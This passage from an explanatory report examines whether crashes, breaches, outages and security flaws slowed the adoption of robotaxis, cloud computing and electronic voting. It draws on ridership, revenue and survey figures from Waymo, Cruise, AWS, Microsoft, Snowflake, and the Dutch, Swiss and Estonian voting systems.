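The company cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The crash had contributed to both. Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October, while Cruise offered no driverless rides. Still, a carmaker can abandon robotaxis without a crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 because they no longer expected it to pay off soon enough.

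### Did fear reduce testing or ridership?

The algorithm aversion experiments discussed earlier suggest that people quickly lose confidence in a machine once they see it make a mistake. AAA, the largest US motoring organization, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The table shows the survey results alongside the test miles that companies reported to the California DMV, whose reporting year runs from December to November.

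| Year | US drivers afraid to ride | Test miles in California |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78% early in the year, 63% at the end | 0.5 million |
| 2018 | 73% in April | 2.0 million |
| 2019 | 71% | 2.9 million |
| 2020 | not comparable | 2.0 million |
| 2021 | 54% | 4.1 million |
| 2022 | 55% | 5.7 million |
| 2023 | 68% | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 66% | 4.5 million |

The share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 63% to 73% after the Tempe crash. Each survey included about a thousand people, so a ten-point difference is unlikely to be chance. But Tempe may not account for the whole increase, because a driver in California was killed the same month when his Tesla crashed while running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Even 73% was lower than the share in early 2017, before a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

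The later figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because AAA began letting people answer that they were unsure. Among the later surveys, the largest increase in the share of people who were afraid came in January 2023, nine months before the Cruise crash. The share was slightly lower in January 2024, three months after the crash, and fell to 61% in early 2025. These national surveys therefore show no increase in fear after the crash.

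Testing in California roughly quadrupled in the year of the Tempe crash. New state rules that allowed companies to test without a safety driver took effect on April 2, 2018, two weeks after Herzberg's death, and Waymo received a permit to do so in October. The increase shows that other companies did not respond to the crash by cutting back in California. The crash may still have reduced testing elsewhere, since Uber did most of its driving in Arizona and Pennsylvania.

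Test mileage fell by half after the Cruise crash, but this is a misleading measure of the industry's pace. Cruise had driven roughly 2.6 million of the 9.1 million test miles in 2023, so its absence explains at most a little over half of the fall. Waymo's test mileage also shrank as it moved its cars into paid service, which the DMV counts separately. Test mileage can therefore fall when a company finishes testing and begins carrying customers.

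Ridership is a better measure. In May 2023, five months before the Cruise crash, Waymo was providing more than 10,000 rides a week and planned to provide ten times as many by the following summer. In August 2024, it reported 100,000 paid rides a week. Waymo would probably have missed its target if the crash had frightened many riders away from robotaxis. But the target is a poor estimate of what ridership would have been without the crash, since companies may set targets they expect to beat.

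Surveys of all drivers include many people who live far from any robotaxi service. A company with a few hundred cars in three cities needs only a small number of willing customers, so it can grow tenfold even if most of the country is afraid to ride. Fear would matter more if a service had already attracted everyone who was comfortable with it.

### Waymo's growth through its recalls

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Over the same period, NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars for collisions, traffic violations and passing stopped school buses, and the company issued several recalls.

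| Recall | Vehicles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | Almost 4,000 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes or did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

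The June 2026 figure comes from *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), and the November figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo usually corrects the faults behind its recalls by sending new software to the cars, which can stay in service. Most of these recalls covered all or nearly all of the cars in use, so the number of cars recalled each time rose mainly because the fleet grew. That growth is evidence that recalls did not stop Waymo from adding cars, though it might have added them faster without the faults.

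Some incidents interrupted service. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco shut off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The company suspended rides in the city and resumed them the next day. The Public Utilities Commission demanded an explanation, and Waymo answered its questions in January 2026.

Regulators kept approving expansions in the meantime. On November 21, 2025, the California DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could drive (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accepted Waymo's updated safety plan, which covered a wider territory and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo then opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless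 robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

### What the first freeway pause cost

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (Insurance Journal, 2025). In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger who wrote that the car had gone through cones and sped away from the police.

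Waymo took its cars off freeways that month, issued the June recall and began returning to freeways at the end of July. Because it kept operating on city streets throughout, the pause is a rough test of what happens when an operator withdraws only part of a service.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzed the ridership data that Waymo must report to California.

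| Period in 2026 | Driverless rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| June | About 315,000 |
| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

If weekly rides in California would otherwise have risen in a straight line from April to September, the pause prevented about 650,000 rides between June and August, slightly less than two weeks' worth. This calculation can't detect a lasting loss because it assumes ridership had recovered by September. It may also count an ordinary summer lull as an effect of the pause.

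Ride growth in California had already slowed in the first quarter of 2026, before the construction zone incidents. Rides rose only 8% from April to September, but would have risen about 70% if they had kept doubling every six and a half months, as they had earlier. The freeway pause can't have caused most of that difference, because the slowdown began before it and continued after freeway rides returned.

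Waymo did not slow its deployment much during the pause. Its cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, or that the partial return to freeways left the cars badly distributed.

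Customers' desire for faster trips seems to explain the empty cars better than fear caused by the videos, because rides jumped by about 24% in September, once freeway access had largely returned. Comparing cities with and without freeway service would be a stronger test, but the state's data doesn't allow this within California because it omits the number of trips in each neighborhood.

### The freeway order of November 2026

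The June software update did not solve the problem. In early November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

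The order changed Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Rides on city streets continued, according to *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran).

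Waymo filed two more recalls the following week. It said that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The DMV will lift its order once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. On November 28, Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane fault, and its cars remained off the freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

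The order makes it harder for Waymo to reach its target of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. The most recent detailed count, from September, is 357,000 rides a week in California alone. In the spring, California provided about two-thirds of Waymo's rides. If it still did in September, the national total was about 540,000 a week. If launches elsewhere had reduced California's share to half, the total was about 710,000. The total would have reached one million only if California's share had fallen to 36%.

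Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, raises the possibility of a higher total, about 920,000 rides a week. This looks too high for late summer, when Californians were taking about 288,000 rides a week. Even with freeways open, Waymo would probably have needed very fast growth in its newer cities to meet the target, so if it misses, the freeway order will be only part of the reason.

Waymo kept expanding elsewhere. In late October, it had added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Three weeks after the order, it opened accounts for teenagers in six more cities. AIAIAI.FYI lists a report that Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares that would value it at about $140 billion, up from $126 billion when it raised money in February. No deal had been announced, but the talks give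 no sign that investors were pulling back.

### What did the gatekeepers leave running?

Gatekeepers restricted much less than the whole technology each time. The companies' own halts were wider than the orders they received.

| Company | What the gatekeeper restricted | What the company halted | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Testing in Arizona | Testing in every city | Other companies' testing in Arizona |
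| Cruise, 2023 | Driverless cars in California | Driverless cars in every state | Waymo's service in San Francisco |
| Waymo, 2026 | Driverless cars on California freeways | Freeway rides in every state | Waymo's rides on city streets |

After an incident in one state, a company may stop driving in every state because all its cars run the same software, so a fault in California is probably also present in Arizona. It may also hope to keep other regulators from acting. Counting only official orders would therefore understate how much an incident reduces driving.

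The narrow orders limited the damage to the industry. When the DMV suspended Cruise, people in San Francisco could still ride with Waymo. If California had suspended every robotaxi permit until it understood the crash, Waymo would have lost one of its most important markets just as the company was starting to grow quickly.

The Cruise crash made regulators somewhat more cautious about Waymo. In February 2024, after local officials objected, the Public Utilities Commission paused Waymo's application to expand into Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. The pause could have lasted 120 days, but the commission approved the application on March 1, less than two weeks later.

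### Did the crashes cost the industry years?

One view is that crashes removed weak companies without slowing the industry as a whole. Uber's poor test results, the Safety Board's criticism of Uber's safety culture, and Cruise's problems before October 2023 support this view. The weaknesses that made a serious crash more likely would also have made it harder for these companies to succeed without one.

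However, crashes don't reliably weed out the weaker companies, because they are partly a matter of luck. Cruise was Waymo's main competitor and had a wealthy owner, and it might have corrected its faults if it had kept its permits. Regulators have also restricted Waymo, the most successful company in the industry.

Waymo probably missed its 2018 target for trips because driving without a human turned out to be harder than it had expected. In March of that year, nine days after Herzberg's death, it announced plans for up to 20,000 new cars that could provide a million trips a day within a few years. Eight years later it was providing 500,000 trips a week, about a fourteenth as many. The opposing view is that the crashes delayed the industry by years, but Waymo had no fatal crash of its own after Herzberg's death and kept testing.

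A rough calculation also suggests a delay of months. Suppose that without its crash, Cruise would have grown as large as Waymo and taken none of Waymo's customers. The industry would then be providing twice as many rides. At Waymo's growth rate between 2024 and 2026, rides double in about six and a half months, so the crash would have delayed the industry by that long. The true delay could be shorter, because Cruise might have failed anyway, as Argo AI did, and would have taken some customers from Waymo.

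The delay could also be longer. Competition from Cruise might have pushed Waymo to expand faster or charge less, and the delay from a lower growth rate increases over time. The crashes may also have led every company to keep its safety drivers longer, which would not show up in a comparison between companies.

The Tempe crash may also have slowed federal legislation. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 that would have let companies deploy far more cars without standard controls such as steering wheels, but the Senate never passed its version. Several senators had objected on safety grounds before the crash, so the bill might have failed anyway. Its failure mattered little to Waymo, whose cars had steering wheels, but more to Cruise, which was developing a vehicle without one.

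The crashes probably delayed robotaxis by months rather than years, mostly by taking Cruise off the road. Technical difficulty and cost explain more of the gap between 2018 forecasts and actual deployment. The crashes hurt the two companies far more than the industry. At Cruise, the damage came mainly from the actions of a regulator and the company's owner, while the share of Americans afraid to ride in self-driving cars barely changed.

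## Did breaches and outages slow the move to cloud computing?

Moving to the cloud means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of using one's own machines. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Unlike robotaxi companies, which can lose their permits, most organizations need no permit to use the cloud, so a breach or outage can slow the move mainly by changing customers' minds.

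Security was a leading objection to cloud computing between about 2010 and 2014. A company that moved its files to the cloud gave up physical control of them, shared machines with other customers and had to trust the provider's employees. It might not know which country held its data, or which governments could demand to see it.

### What did European firms fear, and what did they do?

In early 2014 Eurostat asked firms with at least ten employees what limited their use of the cloud. Of the firms that already used it, 39% named the risk of a security breach, more than named any other reason, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014). Of the firms that did not use it, 42% named a lack of knowledge and 37% named the risk of a breach, according to Whelan (2015).

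As with online banking, the group more worried about security also used the technology more. Saran (2014), in *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe*, reports that 57% of large firms named the risk of a breach as a concern, compared with 38% of small and medium-sized firms. In the same report, 24% of large firms used public cloud services, twice the share of smaller firms. Large firms probably had more to lose from a breach but also more to gain from the cloud.

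The share of EU firms paying for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. It grew by an average of 3.1 percentage points a year up to 2023 and 3.7 points a year after that, even though two of the incidents described below took place in 2023 and 2024. In Cyprus, the share fell from 52.9% in 2023 to 51.4% in 2025 (Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026)), but a change that small in one country may be due to chance.

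The 2014 survey gives only a loose upper limit on how long fear of breaches delayed cloud adoption. If every non-user that named breach risk would otherwise have bought cloud services, about 48% of firms would have used them in 2014, a level the EU did not reach until about ten years later. The true delay must be much shorter, because firms could give several reasons for not using the cloud, and many would have had another reason to wait even without the fear of a breach. In Finland's part of the survey, 42% of non-users named a lack of expertise, 28% data security, 26% cost and 23% legal uncertainty (Statistics Finland, 2014).

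This limit also applies to a general fear of breaches, which may have little to do with any particular incident. A firm that has never read about a data theft can still worry about giving its files to an outside company.

Firms also had to compare the cloud with their own servers, which hackers can break into too. Ponemon Institute's *Data Breach* (2014) reports a survey of 1,059 European IT staff, which the cloud security company Netskope sponsored. In it, 64% said using the cloud weakened their ability to protect confidential information, but 54% said their own systems were no more secure than the cloud. By 2025, 65.5% of the EU firms that paid for cloud services were buying security software as a cloud service, according to EUbusiness' *53% of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*.

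### The 2013 forecast and its outcome

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, including a program called PRISM through which it obtained users' data from US internet companies. Two months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, predicted that US cloud providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Like the forecasters who studied online banking in 2006 and 2007, the think tank was trying to predict how much a loss of trust would change behavior.

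The table gives the figures from Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending outside the US | $75.9 billion | $84.8 billion | $113.9 billion |
| US providers' share without the leaks | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| US providers' share, low estimate of losses | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| US providers' share, high estimate of losses | 80% | 70% | 55% |
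| Loss, low estimate | $3.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Loss, high estimate | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $22.8 billion |

The market shares were Castro's assumptions, based on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, conducted within weeks of the leaks. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had canceled a project with a US provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Castro acknowledged that the data were thin.

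Total cloud spending is the same in both of Castro's scenarios, so the forecast was about customers moving from American to foreign providers. Even if it had been exactly right, the adoption of cloud computing would not have slowed.

Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, or 25% of IT service providers' revenue. That figure also included losses from American customers leaving and from foreign providers losing business over their own governments' spying. Forrester said the estimate held only if customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

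The total cloud market in 2016 was almost exactly the size forecast before the leaks. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2012 that it would reach $207 billion, the figure Castro used, and in September 2016 Gartner estimated that year's market at about $209 billion. Gartner defines the cloud very broadly and includes online advertising, so the close match is partly luck. But a loss as large as Forrester estimated should still have been visible in the total.

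It is harder to tell whether US providers lost the forecast $21.5 billion to $35 billion. AWS's revenue rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That growth does not refute Castro's forecast, because US providers' foreign revenue still grows slightly in its high estimate of losses, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016.

Market shares are a better test. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts European providers' share of their home market at 29% in 2017, while the company's earlier report, *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021), puts it at 26% at the start of that year. Foreign providers, most of them American, therefore held 71% to 74%. Castro had expected US providers to hold 75% of foreign markets in 2016 without the leaks, and 55% under the high estimate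 of losses from them.

The high estimate therefore looks far too pessimistic for Europe, though a loss of a few points is possible. The comparison is rough because Synergy counts a narrower set of services than Castro did. It also leaves out China, where several US technology companies reported lower sales after the leaks.

After 2017, European providers' market share fell, the opposite of what Castro had feared. It reached 15% by 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

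In June 2015, Castro and McQuinn wrote in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the damage would "likely far exceed" $35 billion. They were now counting the whole US technology industry and offered examples instead of a new calculation. Some of the examples are persuasive, such as the American web host Servint, whose foreign customers fell from 60% of its business to about 30%. Others are weak, such as Salesforce, a US cloud software company that lost $124 million in a quarter after the leaks. Its revenue grew by more than a third in that quarter, so the loss can't show that customers were leaving.

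### Four incidents and the year after each

In July 2019 the US bank Capital One announced that a hacker had taken data on about 106 million people from storage it rented from AWS. The hacker, a former AWS employee, had obtained credentials for the storage through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured.

The theft from Microsoft was a failure by the provider. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities. With it they forged logins and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. A government review board later called the theft preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

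In 2024, attackers stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data, by using stolen passwords to log in to accounts that had no second login step. Snowflake and its investigators told roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. The attackers stole call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

A hidden defect in an automated system, not an attacker, caused the AWS outage of October 2025. The system keeps track of the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database, and the defect left other services unable to find the database. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, based on the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). People filed more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organizations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

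The table compares each provider's revenue in the last quarter before the incident became public with its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier and a year later. The final AWS figure comes from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), and the others are from the companies' own results.

| Incident | Revenue measured | Growth in the year before | Growth in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | AWS | 37% | 29% |
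| Microsoft email, 2023 | Microsoft's cloud business | 21% | 21% |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Snowflake's product revenue | 34% | 26% |
| AWS outage, 2025 | AWS | 20% | 39% |

AWS and Snowflake grew more slowly after the two thefts from their customers, but their growth rates had been falling faster before the thefts. AWS's growth rate dropped by 12 percentage points in the year before the Capital One announcement and by 8 in the year after it. Snowflake's dropped by 16 points before the thefts and by 8 after them. A company on an S-curve would slow down like this without any breach. Snowflake also went from about 9,800 customers to about 11,600 in the year after the thefts.

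Even Capital One, which had strong reason to leave AWS after its breach, closed the last of its own data centers in 2020 and ran everything in the cloud. It was years into the move by then, and turning back would have been expensive. Its decision is therefore better evidence about how a breach affects committed customers than about whether it deters new ones.

Microsoft's steady 21% is also hard to interpret, because AI had begun to add to its revenue. Its computing platform, Azure, grew 29% in the spring of 2024, and AI services supplied about 8 of those percentage points, up from about 1 a year earlier. Azure's older services were therefore growing more slowly than before the theft. Customers were also cutting cloud costs in those years, so the slowdown may not reflect a loss of trust.

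Demand for AI makes the effect of the AWS outage even harder to assess. Haranas reports that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year, after 12 consecutive quarters of accelerating growth. If an incident reduced the industry's growth by a few percentage points, the effect would not be visible in those figures.

The outage's apparent effect on AWS depends on which rival is used to control for the boom. AWS grew by 20% in the year before the outage and by 39% in the year after. Over the same period, Azure's growth rate rose from about 40% to 48%, and Google Cloud's rose from 34% to 103%. AWS's growth rate therefore rose by about 11 points more than Azure's but 50 points less than Google Cloud's. Neither rival seems to be a suitable comparison group.

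AWS's share of the market fell from 29% to 26% over that year, a drop worth about $5 billion a quarter. The outage may have contributed, but AWS had also lost about two points in the year before it. Most of that money went to other cloud providers.

Worried customers can even increase cloud revenue. InfoQ (2025) reports that the AWS outage prompted discussions about backup systems, running software in several regions and leaving the public cloud. A customer that rents a second set of servers elsewhere pays more for the same work. To find out how many customers an incident deterred, researchers would need to follow exposed and unexposed firms, as Gogolin and colleagues did for bank branches.

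### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, an outage took down Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and parts of Teams and Copilot. It affected businesses and public agencies in more than 70 countries, according to *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026). Hospitals and schools had trouble, and some courts postponed cases. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it looked like "one of the biggest outages of all time" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*).

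*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the outage to a defect in a July update to the servers that direct traffic. The defect appeared only under heavy load, and Microsoft had tested the update mostly on weaker machines, where the defect did less harm. In November an unrelated fault took almost 14% of these servers out of service just as extra traffic arrived from Teams. Each server that failed passed its load to the next, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

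An outage like this gives customers a more direct reason to leave the cloud than most breaches do, because organizations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines kept working. Haranas, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Microsoft-Ausfall*, interviewed companies that sell and manage Microsoft's services. One reported that more customers were asking about switching to Google. Another had started looking into email systems that customers could run themselves. A third had received no complaints, partly because, according to the article, the company gives customers backup ways to communicate.

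Only the second response would reduce cloud adoption. Moving to Google leaves it unchanged, and adding a backup provider may increase it. A few resellers made these remarks within days of a 35-hour outage, and resellers may earn money from a migration. Customers usually need months to replace an email system, so it will be some time before revenue figures show how many did.

Microsoft reacted to an M365 outage faster than its customers could. It declared an internal "Code Red," according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*.

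### What changed instead of adoption

Cloud providers typically secure the buildings, machines and underlying software, while customers control who can log in and who can open which files. Under this division of responsibility, the Capital One and Snowflake thefts were largely the customers' failures, although Snowflake could have required a second login step. A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million but did not fine Amazon, its cloud provider.

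This division may have protected the cloud's reputation. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people expected less trouble elsewhere when they blamed a brand than when they blamed an algorithm. A company that reads about a badly configured firewall at Capital One can likewise decide to check its own firewall and go ahead with the move. Companies could not reassure themselves this way after the theft from Microsoft, because no setting would have protected the victims from a forged login.

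The incidents did lead providers to close particular gaps:

- In November 2019, AWS introduced a safeguard that made the technique used against Capital One harder.
- Microsoft gave more customers free access to the detailed activity logs that had helped the US State Department discover the 2023 theft. Before that, customers had to pay extra for them.
- Snowflake made a second login step the default for people using new accounts, and then began phasing out logins with only a password.

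AWS also commits to publishing an account of the causes of any major outage and keeping it available for at least five years. Customers can use these reports to judge whether a failure could affect them again, though AWS writes the reports itself.

Certification addressed the older fear of trusting another company with one's data. Customers can rarely inspect a provider's data center, so outside auditors check it against a published standard. The US government began certifying cloud services for its agencies in 2011, before any of the four incidents. Certificates probably made it easier for banks and public agencies to move to the cloud, but they do not guarantee safety, as Microsoft held many of them when the hackers read its customers' email.

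Using several providers protects against an outage at one of them, but it costs more and requires staff who know each system. It also gives attackers more places to try. For a small firm, occasional hours without email may be cheaper than paying for a second system all year.

### Is European demand for local providers about security?

European governments have started to buy more cloud services from local companies. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, and the Dutch government signed an agreement with the German provider StackIT. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) also reports that demand for software from the German company Nextcloud has grown fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began, and that demand for T-Systems' locally controlled cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Both figures come from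 the sellers, who gave no totals.

IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026) attributes Europe's faster move away from US cloud services to Trump's return, US restrictions on some technologies, and recent cloud outages. A T-Systems executive also pointed to the International Criminal Court, which temporarily lost access to Microsoft services after the US sanctioned its prosecutor. Microsoft has denied cutting off the court.

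Politics seems to matter more than security failures. Buyers now ask who controls the encryption keys, which country's law applies and whether they could move to another provider. Being able to move would help after an outage, but the other two conditions mainly protect against a foreign government. One company that qualified for the Commission's contracts, S3NS, is a joint venture of Google Cloud and the French defense company Thales. Because it relies on Google's technology, it makes little sense as protection against a defect in Google's software, but more sense as protection against an order from American authorities.

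A local provider isn't necessarily more reliable. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg belonging to OVHcloud, France's largest cloud company, and took millions of websites offline.

The demand for local providers is also older than the leaks and outages. Castro quotes the head of T-Systems arguing in 2011 that a German or European certificate would help local providers, because American companies could be forced to hand over data. In 2012 the European Commission wrote that its cloud strategy was about "better competing against the United States in particular." France put public money into two local providers, Numergy and Cloudwatt, and Cloudwatt closed in 2020. The leaks and outages gave supporters of local providers a stronger argument for a policy they already favored. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) reports that members of the European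 Parliament again called for public bodies to buy more European services after the Microsoft outage.

The shift is still small. The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of what Europe spent on the cloud in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google still hold more than 70% of the European market. The shift could be larger than the published figures suggest. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) notes that US suppliers of storage and related equipment publish few figures for Europe, and that the AI boom could hide losses there.

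## Which failures did stop or delay a technology?

Online banking, cryptocurrency, self-driving cars and cloud computing all kept spreading after their failures, so these four cases can't show how often a failure stops a technology or what it takes to stop one. Electronic voting, nuclear power and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner are harder tests of whether adoption continues after a failure, because their publicized failures were followed by halts lasting months, years or decades.

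### Electronic voting in three countries

Researchers found ways to attack the voting systems of the Netherlands, Switzerland and Estonia, but nobody showed that an attacker had used these methods to change a result. The three governments reacted very differently.

The Dutch government had promoted voting machines since 1994, and adoption was nearly complete by 2006, according to the OSET Institute. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" took apart several machines made by Nedap, the main supplier. On October 4, 2006, seven weeks before a general election, the group showed on national television that an attacker could make the machines miscount by swapping their program chips. The machines kept no paper record, so a recount could not have revealed such fraud. The group also picked up radio signals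 from the display that could reveal a person's vote.

The minister in charge had the chips replaced and the machines sealed. But when the intelligence agency tested a second brand, made by Sdu, it found that someone outside the polling station might be able to reconstruct the whole screen. The law allowed only machines that kept the ballot secret, so the minister suspended the Sdu machines three weeks before the election. The suspension affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam.

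The remaining machines stayed in use for less than another year. On September 27, 2007, the government announced that it would withdraw the rules for approving voting machines, and four days later an Amsterdam court revoked the approval of every Nedap machine, according to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013). An advisory commission had suggested machines that would print each vote on paper, but a prototype shielded against eavesdropping weighed almost 100 kilograms. On May 16, 2008, the government chose paper ballots. The interior ministry said new equipment offered "insufficient added value over voting by paper and pencil," according to IT World Canada. Dutch voters were still marking paper ballots by hand in 2025.

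Switzerland halted internet voting only temporarily. Its cantons had run trials since 2004, and 14 of the 26 took part in 2015, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Milestones*. In early 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of its new voting system and invited hackers to attack it. Swiss Post reported that none of the roughly 3,200 specialists who took part manipulated a vote. But researchers who read the code found a significant flaw, which the Federal Chancellery announced on March 12 in its *Media releases*.

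Flaws then turned up in the older version, which four cantons were already using. Swissinfo reported that Swiss Post withdrew it from the vote of May 19 and stopped offering it in July, although the Chancellery had no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. The flaws were only part of the reason for the halt. Geneva, which ran the country's other system, had decided in 2018 to close it by February 2020 but closed it early, in June 2019, so the cantons had no system after July.

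Trials resumed in June 2023, when 4,239 people in three cantons voted online, according to Swissinfo. On November 29, 2026, about 28,000 people voted online in St. Gallen, Neuchâtel and Lucerne alone, based on the figures in Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). It was Neuchâtel's first online vote since 2019. Geneva plans to join the trials from June 2027, using Swiss Post's system, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026). Even so, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* lists only six cantons as running trials, fewer than half as many as in 2015. Measured by the number of cantons taking part, the delay is therefore longer than the four-year gap in trials and still growing.

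A worse failure in March 2026 had a smaller effect. Officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes, which went uncounted. Basel-Stadt suspended its trials, but the other cantons carried on. One likely reason is that the problem, according to Swissinfo, lay with the keys for Basel's own ballot box, whereas the 2019 flaws were in software shared by every canton using Swiss Post's system.

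Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005. Voters identify themselves with the chip in their national identity card. On September 5, 2017, six weeks before local elections, the government announced a security flaw in about 750,000 of these cards. The electoral committee decided the next day to keep online voting, and the Supreme Court rejected a political party's appeal against that decision. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections* reports that the court ruled that the mere possibility of an attack did not oblige the committee to cancel. The committee would have to cancel if an attack was sufficiently likely, and it also had to consider whether the attack could significantly affect the result.

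Public opinion hardly changed. The Baltic Times' *ID card security risk causes no changes in attitudes towards e-voting* (2017) reports that 66.9% of Estonians considered online voting necessary in April 2017 and 63.8% did in September, just after the announcement. The share who considered it unnecessary rose from 27.6% to 31.8%. If the April survey was as large as the September one, which included 1,468 people, the fall in the first figure could be due to chance, but the rise in the second probably wasn't.

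| Estonian election | Share of votes cast online |
|---|---|
| Local, 2013 | 21.2% |
| Parliamentary, 2015 | 30.5% |
| Local, October 2017 | 31.7% |
| Parliamentary, 2019 | 43.8% |
| Local, 2021 | 46.9% |
| Parliamentary, 2023 | 51.1% |
| Local, 2025 | 45.6% |

Cybernetica, which built the system, compares 2017 with the local elections of 2013 in *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software*. This makes the increase look large, but nearly all of it had happened by 2015. The card flaw may have reduced growth in 2017, but the rise of 12 percentage points by 2019 rules out a large lasting effect. Solvak (2019), in *Online Elections*, reports that trust in online voting averaged nearly 70% from 2005 to 2019. The share has stopped rising in local elections, but only years after the flaw. The 2021 figure comes from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, and the 2025 figure is calculated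 from the official count in Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025).

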